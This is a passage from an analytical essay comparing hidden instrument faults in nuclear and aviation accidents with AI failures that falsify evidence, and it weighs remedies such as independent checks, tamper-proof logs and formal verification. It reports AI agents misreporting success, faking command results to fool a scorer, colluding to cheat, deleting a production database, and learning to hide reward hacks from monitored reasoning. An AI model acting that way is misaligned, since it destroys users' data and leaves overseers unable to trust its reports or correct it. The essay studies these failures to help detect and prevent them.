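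One mistake came from a rule in the fixed procedure. The prompt instructed the model to prefer the anomaly that began earliest, which seemed reasonable because causes come before effects. But the earliest anomaly was plainly a poor proxy for the cause in these data, probably because many of the 30-minute periods opened with leftover disturbance from the previous fault. When the researchers deleted the rule, the number of Market 2 cases solved rose from 11 to 19 out of 78, and the median error in the starting time fell from 700 seconds to 34. They tried this once on one dataset, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

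These problems are hard to see in the model's answers. Gopal and Krishnan required the model to list its evidence, explain why it had ruled out alternatives and set out a chain of causes, so a wrong diagnosis has the same parts as a right one. An engineer who sees a complete argument has less reason to check the raw data.

A wrong diagnosis fits the definition of AI-corrupted diagnosis when the AI's own earlier action caused the failure and the AI then blames something else. If a disk fails and the AI blames the network, the diagnosis is wrong, but the AI didn't cause the fault, and the measurements that could expose its error are intact. OpenRCA does not test cases where the AI caused the failure, which will become more common as companies use agents both to change their software and to investigate what went wrong.

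### Forty-four deliberate acts

*Documented AI Agent Incidents* is the best-known list of cases in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions. METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, collected the 44 cases for a study of risks at AI companies in February and March 2026. METR found 18 in its own tests and 24 in public documents, of which 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies in the study supplied the other two anonymously.

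In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR grades each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended) and deception (the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal evidence, such as lying to a user). In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent did both. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* cites an example from METR's work in which an agent made a fake screenshot.

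METR also found that no agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcripts or other logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases if someone had applied it. Like the standby instruments on Qantas 72, the logs in these cases were unaffected by the fault. The agents made false statements to people, which anyone could have contradicted by reading the logs.

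The list shows what agents have done but not how often. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and included only those it considered most interesting. Anthropic's large share of the incidents may reflect how much it publishes. METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses that participants could redact information or withdraw silently. Because the list includes only detected incidents, it also cannot show how many went undetected. This matters most for the finding about logs, because an agent that erased its traces well would be the least likely to appear on the list.

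Later events have made that finding less reassuring. In July 2026, agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI found an unapproved way to exchange messages and helped one another cheat, and hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in more than 96 of them, agents had deliberately faked command results by making it look as if they had run one command while running another. In one case, a command that included a pause returned instantly, with the wrong text.

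The agents also altered some logs, but not the ones the transcripts came from, and the investigators saw no successful edit of the originals. So the transcripts accurately recorded false results, much as the Qantas unit's parity check passed wrong values. The false results the investigators saw were easy to notice, and the agents were mostly trying to get past an automatic scorer, seldom to deceive people. But a few months after METR compiled its list, a finding that "none erased the logs" was no longer enough to show that the logs were true.

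### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software handles bookings and payments for car rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, the agent was a coding tool from Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working on a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, it used a broadly authorised access key to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. This also deleted the backups stored on that volume. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* puts the outage at 30 hours. Railway later helped recover data.

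This did far more immediate damage than a false test report would have, but none of these accounts describes falsified evidence. The service stopped working, so PocketOS and its customers could hardly miss the failure. A headline in the incident database quotes the agent as admitting, "I violated every principle I was given". That admission is no better an explanation than the Replit agent's, but it did not mislead anyone about the cause.

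Losing the backups made recovery harder but did not by itself make the error harder to find. If the only record of the agent's commands had been on the deleted volume, PocketOS would have lost the evidence along with the data. But the deletion went through Railway's systems, so PocketOS could in principle learn of it from a source outside the agent's control. On the known facts, the AI error caused great harm but did not impair the company's ability to diagnose it.

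### Mistake or concealment

The agents that faked command results in July 2026 did so deliberately, to hide cheating from a scorer. METR's 44 cases are also deliberate acts, because METR selected them for that reason. Both sets of cases are therefore evidence about concealment, and the accidents at Three Mile Island and on the two flights are a poor guide to them. Other cases are harder to classify as deliberate or accidental.

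| False or harmful output | Evidence it falsified | Was it meant to conceal? |
|---|---|---|
| Browser agent's "finished" after a forged reply | Whether the return had gone through | Probably not, since the agent had itself received false information |
| Passing tests that repeat the agent's misreading | Whether the code met the specification | Probably not |
| Clean report when the session held signs of a defect | Whether the work was complete | Unclear |
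| Replit agent's fake data and misreported test | Whether the application worked | Unclear |
| Replit agent's statement that rollback was impossible | Whether the data could be restored | Probably not |
| PocketOS deletion | None known | Does not apply |
| Faked command results, July 2026 | What the agent had run | Yes, from an automatic scorer |

The agent's statement that the deletion was irreversible was probably a mistake rather than an attempt to play down its error, because it made the error look worse. Fortune reports that Lemkin was unsure whether the agent had made up its answer or did not know about the recovery options, and either is possible.

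The fake data are more suspicious because they made the agent's work look better. However, programmers routinely fill unfinished applications with made-up people, and an agent trained on their code could do the same without intending to deceive the owner. Lemkin interpreted the behaviour as "covering up", but his posts do not show whether the agent produced the data to hide the bugs or to make a broken feature run.

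When an agent fails and then reports no problems, the same difficulty arises on a larger scale. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* distinguishes an overclaim from an ordinary factual error because the agent's own records, already available to it, contradict the claim. That makes ignorance a weaker excuse, but it does not prove concealment. In *Multi-step SWE*, many agents found evidence of a defect and explained it away, as William Zewe did with the hot drain pipe at Three Mile Island, though nobody thinks he was hiding a leak.

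A consistent bias towards good news does not by itself show intent. Undirected errors can be consistent too, since training could make an agent's reports too favourable without the agent pursuing any aim when it writes them. Varying whether the agent has reason to expect a check would give better evidence. If its false reports were rarer when it expected someone to rerun the tests than when it did not, they would no longer count as undirected. Nobody can now run that experiment on the Replit agent as it was in July 2025, so its fake data will probably stay in the unclear group.

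## Which of the remedies work for AI systems

Replit's agent told Jason Lemkin that rollback was impossible, but he tried it anyway and got his data back. Operators can often check an AI agent's work this way, without deciding whether a false report was a mistake or a deception. The engineering remedies for reactors and airliners all have counterparts for AI agents, but researchers have tested some of these counterparts much more thoroughly than others.

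### Checking the record instead of the report

An acoustic sensor on a relief valve responds to escaping steam, regardless of the command the valve received. The counterpart for an AI agent is a program that inspects the result directly by querying a database, opening a file or running a test. The agent must not be able to change this program or its output, or one mistake could corrupt both the work and the check.

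*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline's agent that tells a customer "refund of $686 processed to your card" when the database has no record of the refund. Suppose the customer had switched to a cheaper flight, and the airline runs a separate program after every such conversation that can read the payment company's records but not change them. The program calculates the refund from the two fares and looks for a matching payment.

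| The agent says | The independent check reads | The operator should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Refund of $686 processed | One payment of $686 to the customer's card | The airline has paid the refund |
| Refund of $686 processed | No payment | The refund did not happen, however the agent explains it. Pay it, and check the agent's other recent refunds |
| Refund of $686 processed | Two payments of $686 | The agent has paid twice. Stop it before it handles another refund |
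| No refund was possible | One payment of $686 | The airline has already paid, so do not pay again |
| Refund of $686 processed | No answer from the payment system | Unknown. Repeat the check before confirming anything to the customer |

The program has to calculate the refund itself. If the agent misread a fare and the customer was owed $586, a program that searched for the agent's figure of $686 would find that payment and confirm the mistake. The program should also check the payment company's record rather than the booking system's, because an agent that can edit the booking system could mark a ticket "refunded" there without any money moving.

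Advani studied 9,876 runs of simulated customer-service tasks by models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In the airline tasks, agents succeeded 1,404 times and falsely claimed success about 177 times. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about one claim in nine was false. If an independent check wrongly confirmed 1 in 100 of the false claims and never rejected a true one, only about 1 in 800 of the claims it confirmed would be false.

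Customers can sometimes check an AI system's work themselves. False claims of success made up 45 per cent of failures in the airline tasks and 47 per cent in retail, but only 3 per cent in telecom, where the simulated customer could verify the result independently. Advani calls this promising but says researchers need to test more settings of this kind to establish the cause, since the telecom tasks may have differed in other ways.

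According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), direct checks are strongest where the result has a definite structure, such as a database field, test result or transaction receipt. A company can query a payment record, but no database field shows whether a market analysis is sound. The paper also warns that an agent can game the check, for instance by changing the object under test or selecting evidence that makes a wrong action look successful. It recommends fixing the objective and the source of the measurements before the agent starts work, wherever possible.

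### Agents that test their own work

After Qantas 72, Northrop Grumman worked on helping its air data unit detect its own bad data. An AI agent can likewise test its work and report when it has failed. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents wrote code to make robots handle objects, and an independent program judged the results. When OpenAI's Astra failed, it correctly reported the failure in 70 per cent of cases and claimed success in 15 per cent. Two systems built on Anthropic's Opus models claimed success in 34 and 27 per cent of their failures. The remaining failed attempts ended with no claim, sometimes because the agent had used up its budget. This is safer than a false claim of success, because an operator can see that the report is missing.

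Other tests with robots gave worse results. In *RUIBench* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, claimed to have completed the task in 82 per cent of its failed attempts, and OpenAI's Codex did so in 71 per cent. Telling an agent when one of its actions had failed lowered the share of failed attempts it reported as complete only from 87.5 to 81.2 per cent. Automatic retries lowered it to 75 per cent, but the agents did not complete more tasks. A check on each action can miss the failure of the whole task, because a robot may close its gripper, lift and turn exactly as instructed and still leave the cup on the table.

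An agent that designs its own test can also design it badly. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failed runs, 35 of which ended with a final report. All 35 reports stated that the agent had verified every requirement. The agents could not see the grader's criteria, so they had to invent their own. One agent compared the picture from a circuit design with the one from its own software model. It held the design's output at one frame, advanced the model until a different frame gave a difference of zero, and took the zero as proof that every pixel matched.

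An agent's admission of failure is therefore useful and easy to obtain, but its claim of success still needs an outside check. In three of the 35 runs, the agent noticed a discrepancy and blamed something other than its own work, such as a defect in its test program. The grader later failed the agent on the item it had dismissed.

### Proofs that a computer checks

In formal verification, an author writes a precise statement about a program, called a specification, and a proof that the program satisfies it, both in a language such as Lean or Rocq. A small program called the kernel checks whether each step of the proof follows from the rules of logic. A proof with an invalid step fails, even if a confused or dishonest author sounds certain about it. This is the strongest AI counterpart of a sensor on the valve itself, because the check is made on the proof and does not depend on the author's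 account of it.

Until recently, formal verification took too much work for most software. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, note that verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines, took experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

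The project started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether any makes it crash. A fuzz test covers only the inputs it tries. Claude instead had to prove that each test program would exit normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition the programmers had declared must hold). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs for all 239 test programs. Claude also found and patched bugs, some of which had gone undetected for years.

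A proof covers only the property in its specification. A decompression library that returned an empty file for every input would never crash, so it could satisfy this property and still be useless. The proofs also rely on a model of the computer, with one type of processor, a fixed amount of memory and a simplified description of Linux. EconoTimes notes that the proofs do not rule out other bugs in the libraries.

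The specification can also contain the author's mistake. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from a benchmark in which an AI had to translate a deliberately false step into Lean:

3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51

The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The AI's translation required x to be zero or a positive whole number. No such x makes a power of 3 equal to 5, so the premise is impossible and any conclusion logically follows from it. A kernel would correctly accept a proof of the translated statement, even though the original step is wrong. Similarly, the electronics of the water gauge at Fukushima Unit 1 worked correctly on a misleading input.

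Such translation errors were common in *Beyond Compilation* (2026), which asked AI systems to translate 227 university-level mathematical statements into Lean. One agent produced well-formed Lean for 87.2 per cent of them, but two AI judges agreed that the meaning was right for only 57.7 per cent. People then reviewed the agent's rejected translations and confirmed that 23.8 per cent of all the statements had translations that were well formed but wrong. If an agent writes both the specification and the proof, it can carry a misunderstanding from one to the other without the kernel detecting it.

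One defence is to prevent the AI agents that write proofs from changing the specification. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. A human-guided agent wrote the specifications, and the system accepted other agents' proofs only if Lean's kernel checked them against the approved version. The agents generated about 6.5 million lines of proof, but people need to review only the specifications and processor description. These total about 26,000 lines, which is 1/250 as much text but still the length of several books.

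*Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same division of work for part of a data-compression library, with agents building the proofs and people keeping authority over the specifications. AI can also help with the review. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a specification matched a plain-language requirement. Its method's average recall, the share of each category that it classified correctly, was 8.2 to 9.8 percentage points higher than that of a model asked once. But the reviewer is still a model, and it may misread the requirement as the first one did.

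### When a second observer adds information

Kim, Garg and colleagues found that different models often choose the same wrong answer, and they can also be misled by the same persuasive wording. Advani had five models judge whether customer-service agents had finished their tasks, and measured how often each judge rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and no judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. Confident closing language made the judges more likely to accept a task as complete, whether or not it was.

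A simple statistical program that learned word patterns from labelled examples scored 0.83 on new tasks, but it might do worse on agents that phrase their reports differently. The judges were also fairly old models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer ones may be harder to persuade.

A second check helps most when the agent has not checked its own work. *RUIBench* gave a fresh judge only the final camera images that the agent had already received, and the judge recognised 70 per cent of Claude Code's false claims and 81 per cent of Codex's. The agents had made most of these claims without taking another observation. These figures alone do not show that the judge would be useful in practice, because a judge that rejected every claim would have recognised all the false ones. An operator would also need to know how much good work the judge would reject.

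False rejections become a bigger problem as agents improve. For two of the models in *Beyond Compilation*, a later review found that only 4 of the judges' 54 rejections were for real translation errors. An operator who investigated the other 50 would have good reason to start ignoring the judges, just as operators at Three Mile Island had learned to ignore a hot drain pipe.

A person who reads only the agent's report is at the same disadvantage as a model that reads only the report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* recounts a conversation in which a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent changed the program and said the tables would now exist, but the user restarted the server and saw the same errors. When challenged, the agent found that its routine was discarding every database command because each began with a comment.

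Restarting the server gave the user evidence that the agent had not collected, so the user did not need to understand databases better than the agent. But discovering a false claim this way takes time. The cases in the study needed an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded work by the agent. A separate program could have restarted the server and looked for the errors before the user saw the report.

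### Pausing the agent and restoring the data

Symptom-based procedures let reactor operators restore cooling before they know what has failed. Similarly, an operator can pause an AI agent when an independent check fails or gives no reading, and then restore the last good copy of the data, without knowing why the agent went wrong. Dobbe recommends this general approach, arguing that because AI models can be expected to fail, scrutiny should focus on how well fail-safe measures work.

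Backups must be kept out of the agent's reach. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database also deleted the backups on the same storage volume. A copy in a separate account, under an access key the agent didn't have, would have survived regardless of what the agent believed or intended.

Restoring a backup cannot recall an email or cancel a payment, and it works only if someone notices the error before the last clean backup is deleted. If a company keeps daily backups for 30 days and an agent has been corrupting its records for 40, every backup contains the error. Restoring can also destroy evidence, as restarting the Qantas air data unit may have done, so an operator should save the damaged data and the logs first.

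Pausing is safe only if an unfinished task does no harm. An agent can safely stop halfway through writing a report, but if it stops halfway through a transfer, it may have taken money from one account without adding it to the other. Databases can prevent this by grouping changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. Designers of an agent that controls a moving machine have to choose a safe state in advance, as Airbus did when it programmed the autopilot to hold the aircraft level after losing all air data.

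Nobody seems to have measured how much harm is prevented by pausing an AI agent and rolling back its changes after a mistake. The Replit rollback worked, but it is a single case, and Lemkin already knew that his data were gone. Operators would not pause an agent because of an error they had not noticed, so the remedy depends on an independent check to reveal hidden errors. Researchers could test the combination by planting known errors in agents' work and recording how many led operators to pause the agent, how quickly they did so, and how much data they recovered.

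### Logs kept by separate software

A flight recorder stores what the aircraft did, regardless of what the crew believed. Separate software can keep a similar record for an AI agent by logging each command and its result as they occur, in storage that the agent cannot edit. METR judged that routine monitoring of such records could have caught all 44 incidents on its list.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* provides the best measurement of what logs can reveal. It compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with records of what the agent had done, and found that 162 of the reports (37 per cent) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. This does not mean that 37 per cent of the jobs failed.

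They then had GPT-6 Astra make the same comparison, using a guide to the kinds of false claim they had found in other sessions. It scored 93 per cent on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports, so it could not do well by calling every report faithful. Without the guide, it scored about 13 points lower. This result is much more encouraging than Advani's, though the tasks and measures differ too much for a direct comparison. It suggests that a second model can check reports well if it is recent and is told to compare each claim with the record.

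Even so, a log of actions does not always record their effects. When the researchers classified 395 disputed claims, they could not resolve 56 because the records did not establish the relevant state of the work. For example, a log may show that an agent sent a command to copy a file and received the reply "OK", but not whether the copy was complete, which checking the file would show.

A log can also preserve a false result, as happened in July 2026 when agents faked the output of their commands. It is better for the operating system or the hosting company to keep the log, because either can record which command actually ran. The 93 per cent score came from ordinary coding sessions, so it does not show how well the method would catch agents that fake the results in their own transcripts.

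People outside an AI company usually cannot see its logs. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose giving independent auditors secure access to confidential information so that they can verify the company's safety claims. The paper sets out four levels of assurance, ranging from lower levels where auditors depend more on what the company tells them to a highest level where they could rule out significant deception. As of January 2026, the top two levels were not yet feasible, according to the paper, so outsiders still have to take some of a company's account on trust.

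### What aviation and nuclear regulators say

European aviation regulators treat independent checking as an alternative to certifying an AI tool. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that a tool may need no qualification (formal evidence that it is fit for its purpose) if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If an organisation relies on the outputs for safety without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. This gives companies a reason to build independent checks but does not require them to.

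The passage is about tools that approved organisations use, such as a maintenance company's software, rather than cockpit displays specifically. For AI systems in general, EASA says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. The BEA made the same criticism of the unreliable-airspeed procedure.

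These rules are still being developed. EASA published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also proposed guidance for advanced automation, in which the human user may be far away or absent. With no pilot aboard to turn to a standby instrument, as the Qantas captain did, any independent check would have to be automatic or available from the ground.

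The US FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety favours introducing AI gradually within the existing safety system. It treats software that stops learning before it enters service separately from software that keeps learning afterwards. The roadmap is a plan, not a regulation, and it does not require independent indications.

The NRC has come closer to requiring them, in a policy on digital control systems that is not specific to AI. The 2023 version calls for control-room displays and manual controls that are independent of the digital safety system and unlikely to fail from the same cause, unless the applicant can justify another design as equally safe. The policy would presumably cover an AI built into a reactor's safety system. It might not cover an AI that only advised the operators, even though a false diagnosis could mislead them as badly as a false indicator light.

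## Whether these accidents show that undirected AI errors can escape correction

Independent checks would matter less if people could easily correct AI mistakes without them, and there are good reasons to think they often can. An AI system with no lasting goals should not resist correction, just as a stuck valve does not resist the mechanic who replaces it, so people could keep correcting the system's mistakes until it worked well enough.

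A well-known argument for AI catastrophe depends on systems that resist correction. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) examined the case that people will build powerful AI agents by 2070, that some of these will seek power over humans, and that humanity as a whole will end up disempowered. He put the chance of this at about 5 per cent, and in 2022 raised it to more than 10 per cent. A blocked Pitot probe is not comparable to such an agent, because it has no goals.

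Errors that vary from run to run are also easier to catch. According to *The Hot Mess of AI*, running the model again often fixes them. If a model gives a wrong answer at random in one run out of ten, a majority of five runs will be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. But repetition cannot expose an error that is the same every time or undo the deletion of a database.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes accidents from misuse by people and from misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly acts against its developers' intent. It argues that standard engineering practices, such as layered defences and staged deployment, should make accidents much less likely. The public record suggests that most AI failures are accidents. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) reviewed 92 incidents in a public database and found some malicious intent in only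 eight. People noticed the other 84 without having to overcome an adversary. However, the database could not include errors that nobody noticed, so the count doesn't show how many errors stay hidden.

### The argument that such errors can persist

The opposing argument can be reconstructed as three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can correct a failure only if they have a true sign of it.
2. A fault with no aim can remove or falsify that sign.
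3. AI systems increasingly produce the signs that people rely on, including reports on their own work.
4. Therefore an undirected AI error can hide itself, and may persist long enough to cause severe harm.

Dobbe makes the first claim about control in general. Williams and Yampolskiy apply the second claim to AI. They argue that a system which reports only that it has malfunctioned is easier to fix than one which gives a misleading explanation. They cite two conflicting pressure gauges at Three Mile Island, but the operators there were in fact puzzled by a high water level together with low pressure.

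Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, come closest to making the whole argument. They describe hidden AI failures that "degrade correction" by weakening the people and institutions that would have caught them. But they also include deliberate attacks, and they offer a framework without estimating how common such failures are. None of these authors draws the conclusion about undirected errors as stated above.

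### How well the premises hold

The first premise is slightly too strong, because people sometimes correct a failure without understanding it. According to one of Frederick's accounts, the crew at Three Mile Island closed the block valve because they could think of nothing else to try. But nobody can rely on such luck, so the premise holds if it is limited to *reliable* correction.

The accidents directly support the second premise, which is only that an aimless fault *can* falsify a sign. One clear case is enough to prove this, and the light at Three Mile Island is one. However, the argument requires more than one false sign, because people may have others. The faults in these accidents hid something important, but they didn't hide every sign of trouble. At Three Mile Island, the pressure and temperature readings were correct. The Qantas captain had his standby instruments, and the Air France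 pilots could have inferred the stall from the pitch and the rate of descent. Even at Fukushima, where both water gauges were wrong, everyone knew that the plant had lost power.

An AI error can also leave other evidence intact. Kroll and colleagues discuss a model that chose which patients should receive extra care, using past spending on each patient as a proxy for how ill they were. Because of inequalities in American healthcare, less money had gone to Black patients than to white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. Its developers had worried about bias but missed this. Comparing the model's predictions with the patients' health would have revealed the problem. Checking them against actual spending would not have, because the spending figures could be accurate and the model could predict them well.

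The evidence for the third premise comes from *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), in which researchers gave AI agents ordinary obstacles, such as missing files, refused permissions and web pages that did not load, with no attacker involved. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs, or 65 per cent, the agent did something unsafe of at least medium severity. In half of those, or about a third of all runs, it did not tell the user. The paper attributes this behaviour to developers optimizing agents to be helpful and finish tasks, with too few limits on how they recover from errors. The researchers introduced the obstacles on purpose, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower. They found the behaviour by examining what the agents had done, so evidence of it survived.

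AI can also make failures easier to correct. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a simulated household robot that explained its own failures correctly about 90 per cent of the time. Inexperienced users fixed more problems with these explanations. But as with the automated aid in Skitka's experiments, people can benefit from help on average and still do worse when it is wrong.

Nobody seems to have measured what share of the signs of failure now comes from AI systems, so the word "increasingly" rests on the growing use of agents. Kasneci and Kasneci propose a mechanism, *calibration debt*, that gives a reason to expect trouble as that use grows. People rely on a system more after each satisfactory result, while serious failures may be too rare to correct their trust. Kasneci and Kasneci do not measure the size of this effect.

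### How much time people have

The best objection to the conclusion is that both industries corrected the faults. Reactors now have better valve indicators, and Airbus has replaced the algorithm behind the Qantas dives. But these corrections came after the accidents, and the crews and operators had much less time. The Air France crew had less than four and a half minutes, and the Qantas crew had about two. The operators at Three Mile Island had at least an hour and three-quarters, and even that was not enough.

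Whether later correction is good enough depends on how much harm one event can do. If an airline's refund agent makes a small mistake a thousand times, the airline has time to discover the pattern, but a mistake by an agent that controls a chemical plant may do serious harm before anyone notices it.

AI also differs from a valve because one model can work for thousands of organizations at once. Suppose a model makes a certain error in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, and people recognize only 1 in 1,000 of these errors as mistakes. The developer then replaces the model 30 days after someone first recognizes one. The table compares use by one company with use by a thousand companies of the same size.

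| | One company | A thousand companies |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per day | 10,000 | 10 million |
| Errors per day | 1 | 1,000 |
| Average wait until someone recognizes the error | 1,000 days | 1 day |
| Average number of errors by then | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Further errors in the next 30 days | 30 | 30,000 |

Wide use reveals the error much sooner, which supports the reassuring view. But it also means that each day of delay after the discovery does a thousand times as much harm. Early discovery also depends on the report reaching someone who can act on it. Relief valves had stuck open at several reactors before 1979 without the lesson reaching the operators at Three Mile Island, and Northrop Grumman seldom heard about a faulty air data unit unless an airline sent it back.

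Averages don't help if all the errors happen at once. Kroll and colleagues mention a faulty update to a popular security program, which stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets. Those crashes were obvious, but a shared error that left the computers running and corrupted their records would have been harder to find.

### From a local accident to a catastrophe

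None of the three accidents was a catastrophe for humanity. The worst killed 228 people, and its direct harm ended with the aircraft. A fault in one reactor or airliner does not spread to the next. To do far more harm, an undirected AI error would probably have to affect many places that had no other way of working, and do irreversible damage.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a flaw in a shared design can cause repeated accidents and how people can stop them. The second crash came about five months after the first, and the whole fleet then stayed on the ground for well over a year. Air travel could continue because airlines had other types of aircraft. If hospitals or power companies came to depend on one AI model with no substitute, switching it off could be dangerous, so they might keep using it even after discovering a fault.

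People also get repeated chances to find an error that does not adapt. If they have a 10 per cent chance each week, independently of earlier weeks, the probability that the error goes unnoticed for a year is 0.9⁵², or about 0.4 per cent. A system that worked to stay hidden could lower the weekly chance, which an undirected error can't do. Lasting, worldwide harm is therefore less plausible from an undirected error than from the power-seeking agents that Carlsmith considered, though the chance of discovering the error may be close to zero from the start if all the evidence comes from the faulty system.

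*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes accidents among the routes to catastrophe, but it uses "accidental" for any harm that people did not intend, including harm from a system that pursues a badly chosen objective very effectively. Because such a system has a goal, its case lends little support to the claim that errors serving no goal could also lead to catastrophe.

Kroll and colleagues reject the question of AI as a disaster in itself because they think it distracts from how risk arises in particular systems. Their objection has some force against speculation about extinction, but not against the more modest conclusion that an undirected error could cause severe harm in a hospital, a bank or a power grid, the kind of harm they want people to study.

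### Finding out afterwards

People can also correct a fault after the harm is done, if enough evidence remains. The three accidents are encouraging because people started making improvements without a complete explanation. Eight days after Three Mile Island, the NRC told operators how to use their injection pumps, years before anyone knew how much of the core had melted. Airbus made its flight control computers reject the false angles without knowing what had triggered them.

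Missing evidence delayed some corrections after the crash of Air France 447. European regulators restricted the older Thales probes in 2009, while the flight recorders were still on the seabed, but the BEA's recommendations on showing pilots the angle of attack and on the stall warning came in 2011 and 2012, after investigators had read the recorders. Without those recordings, they could hardly have known how the stall warning had behaved.

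Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, observe that investigators of past disasters could work out what had happened and propose reforms. They fear that a large enough AI failure might be neither recoverable nor clear enough to learn from. The melted core and the flight recorders were still there when people finally reached them. The evidence from an AI failure may not survive, since a company may keep its logs for only a few weeks and the websites an agent used may have changed.

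On the other hand, a company can save an exact copy of a model and run it again, which no one could do with the sea-damaged wreck of an Airbus. This is less useful when the failure is rare. If it happens at random in 1 run out of 1,000, investigators need about 3,000 runs from the same conditions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. That may be expensive, but the investigators of Qantas 72 never reproduced the faulty unit's error.

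### A valve does not learn from its light

The most important difference between the accidents and AI is that training changes an AI model in response to the scores its outputs receive, whereas a relief valve does not change in response to its indicator light. If signs of a fault lower the score, training can remove the signs and leave the fault.

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour such as *reward hacking*, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent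 Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and was not part of any production model, so the results are not about Argon itself.

During the run, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less common in the reasoning. Solutions with the features of a hack became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of hacks grew in line with those features, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end:

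| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

A developer who counted suspicious words would have thought that the problem had shrunk by more than half, and one who counted the hacks that the model mentioned would have seen a fall of about 10 per cent. But the total number of hacks rose, and unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. The penalty was probably the cause, because mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty. However, this compares only two runs.

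Other companies have made the same mistake with less obvious results. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI reports that it also accidentally scored models' written reasoning, or "chain of thought" (CoT), in some of its training. It found no clear drop in how well people could monitor the models, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that analysis. According to *anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the cot*, Anthropic did the same in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. So the mistake is easy to make, and its effect probably depends on how strongly and for how long the scores penalize the reasoning. OpenAI expects that enough such pressure would make reasoning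 harder to monitor.

Other changes may be adding to the problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

The Google result falls between an undirected error and deliberate concealment. Training could have made reasoning that mentioned the shortcuts rarer without giving the model any goal of hiding them. But unlike an undirected error, the model's behaviour adapted in a way that made the shortcuts harder to detect. A system can therefore become better at escaping correction even if it has no goal of doing so.

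Engineering has a weak version of this selection. Airlines remove parts that fail visibly, so over time the faults that remain are the ones that do not show. The Qantas air data unit stayed in service after its first fault, but its fault was no harder to detect in 2008 than in 2006. In AI training, the same kind of selection can act on a model's behaviour thousands of times before anyone uses the model.

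This difference strengthens the argument against the reassuring view, but it also makes the accidents a weaker precedent. They show that a fault can be hidden without any aim or adaptation, but they can't be used to estimate how much better hidden a fault becomes when developers unknowingly reward its concealment.

### Whether some accidents are unavoidable

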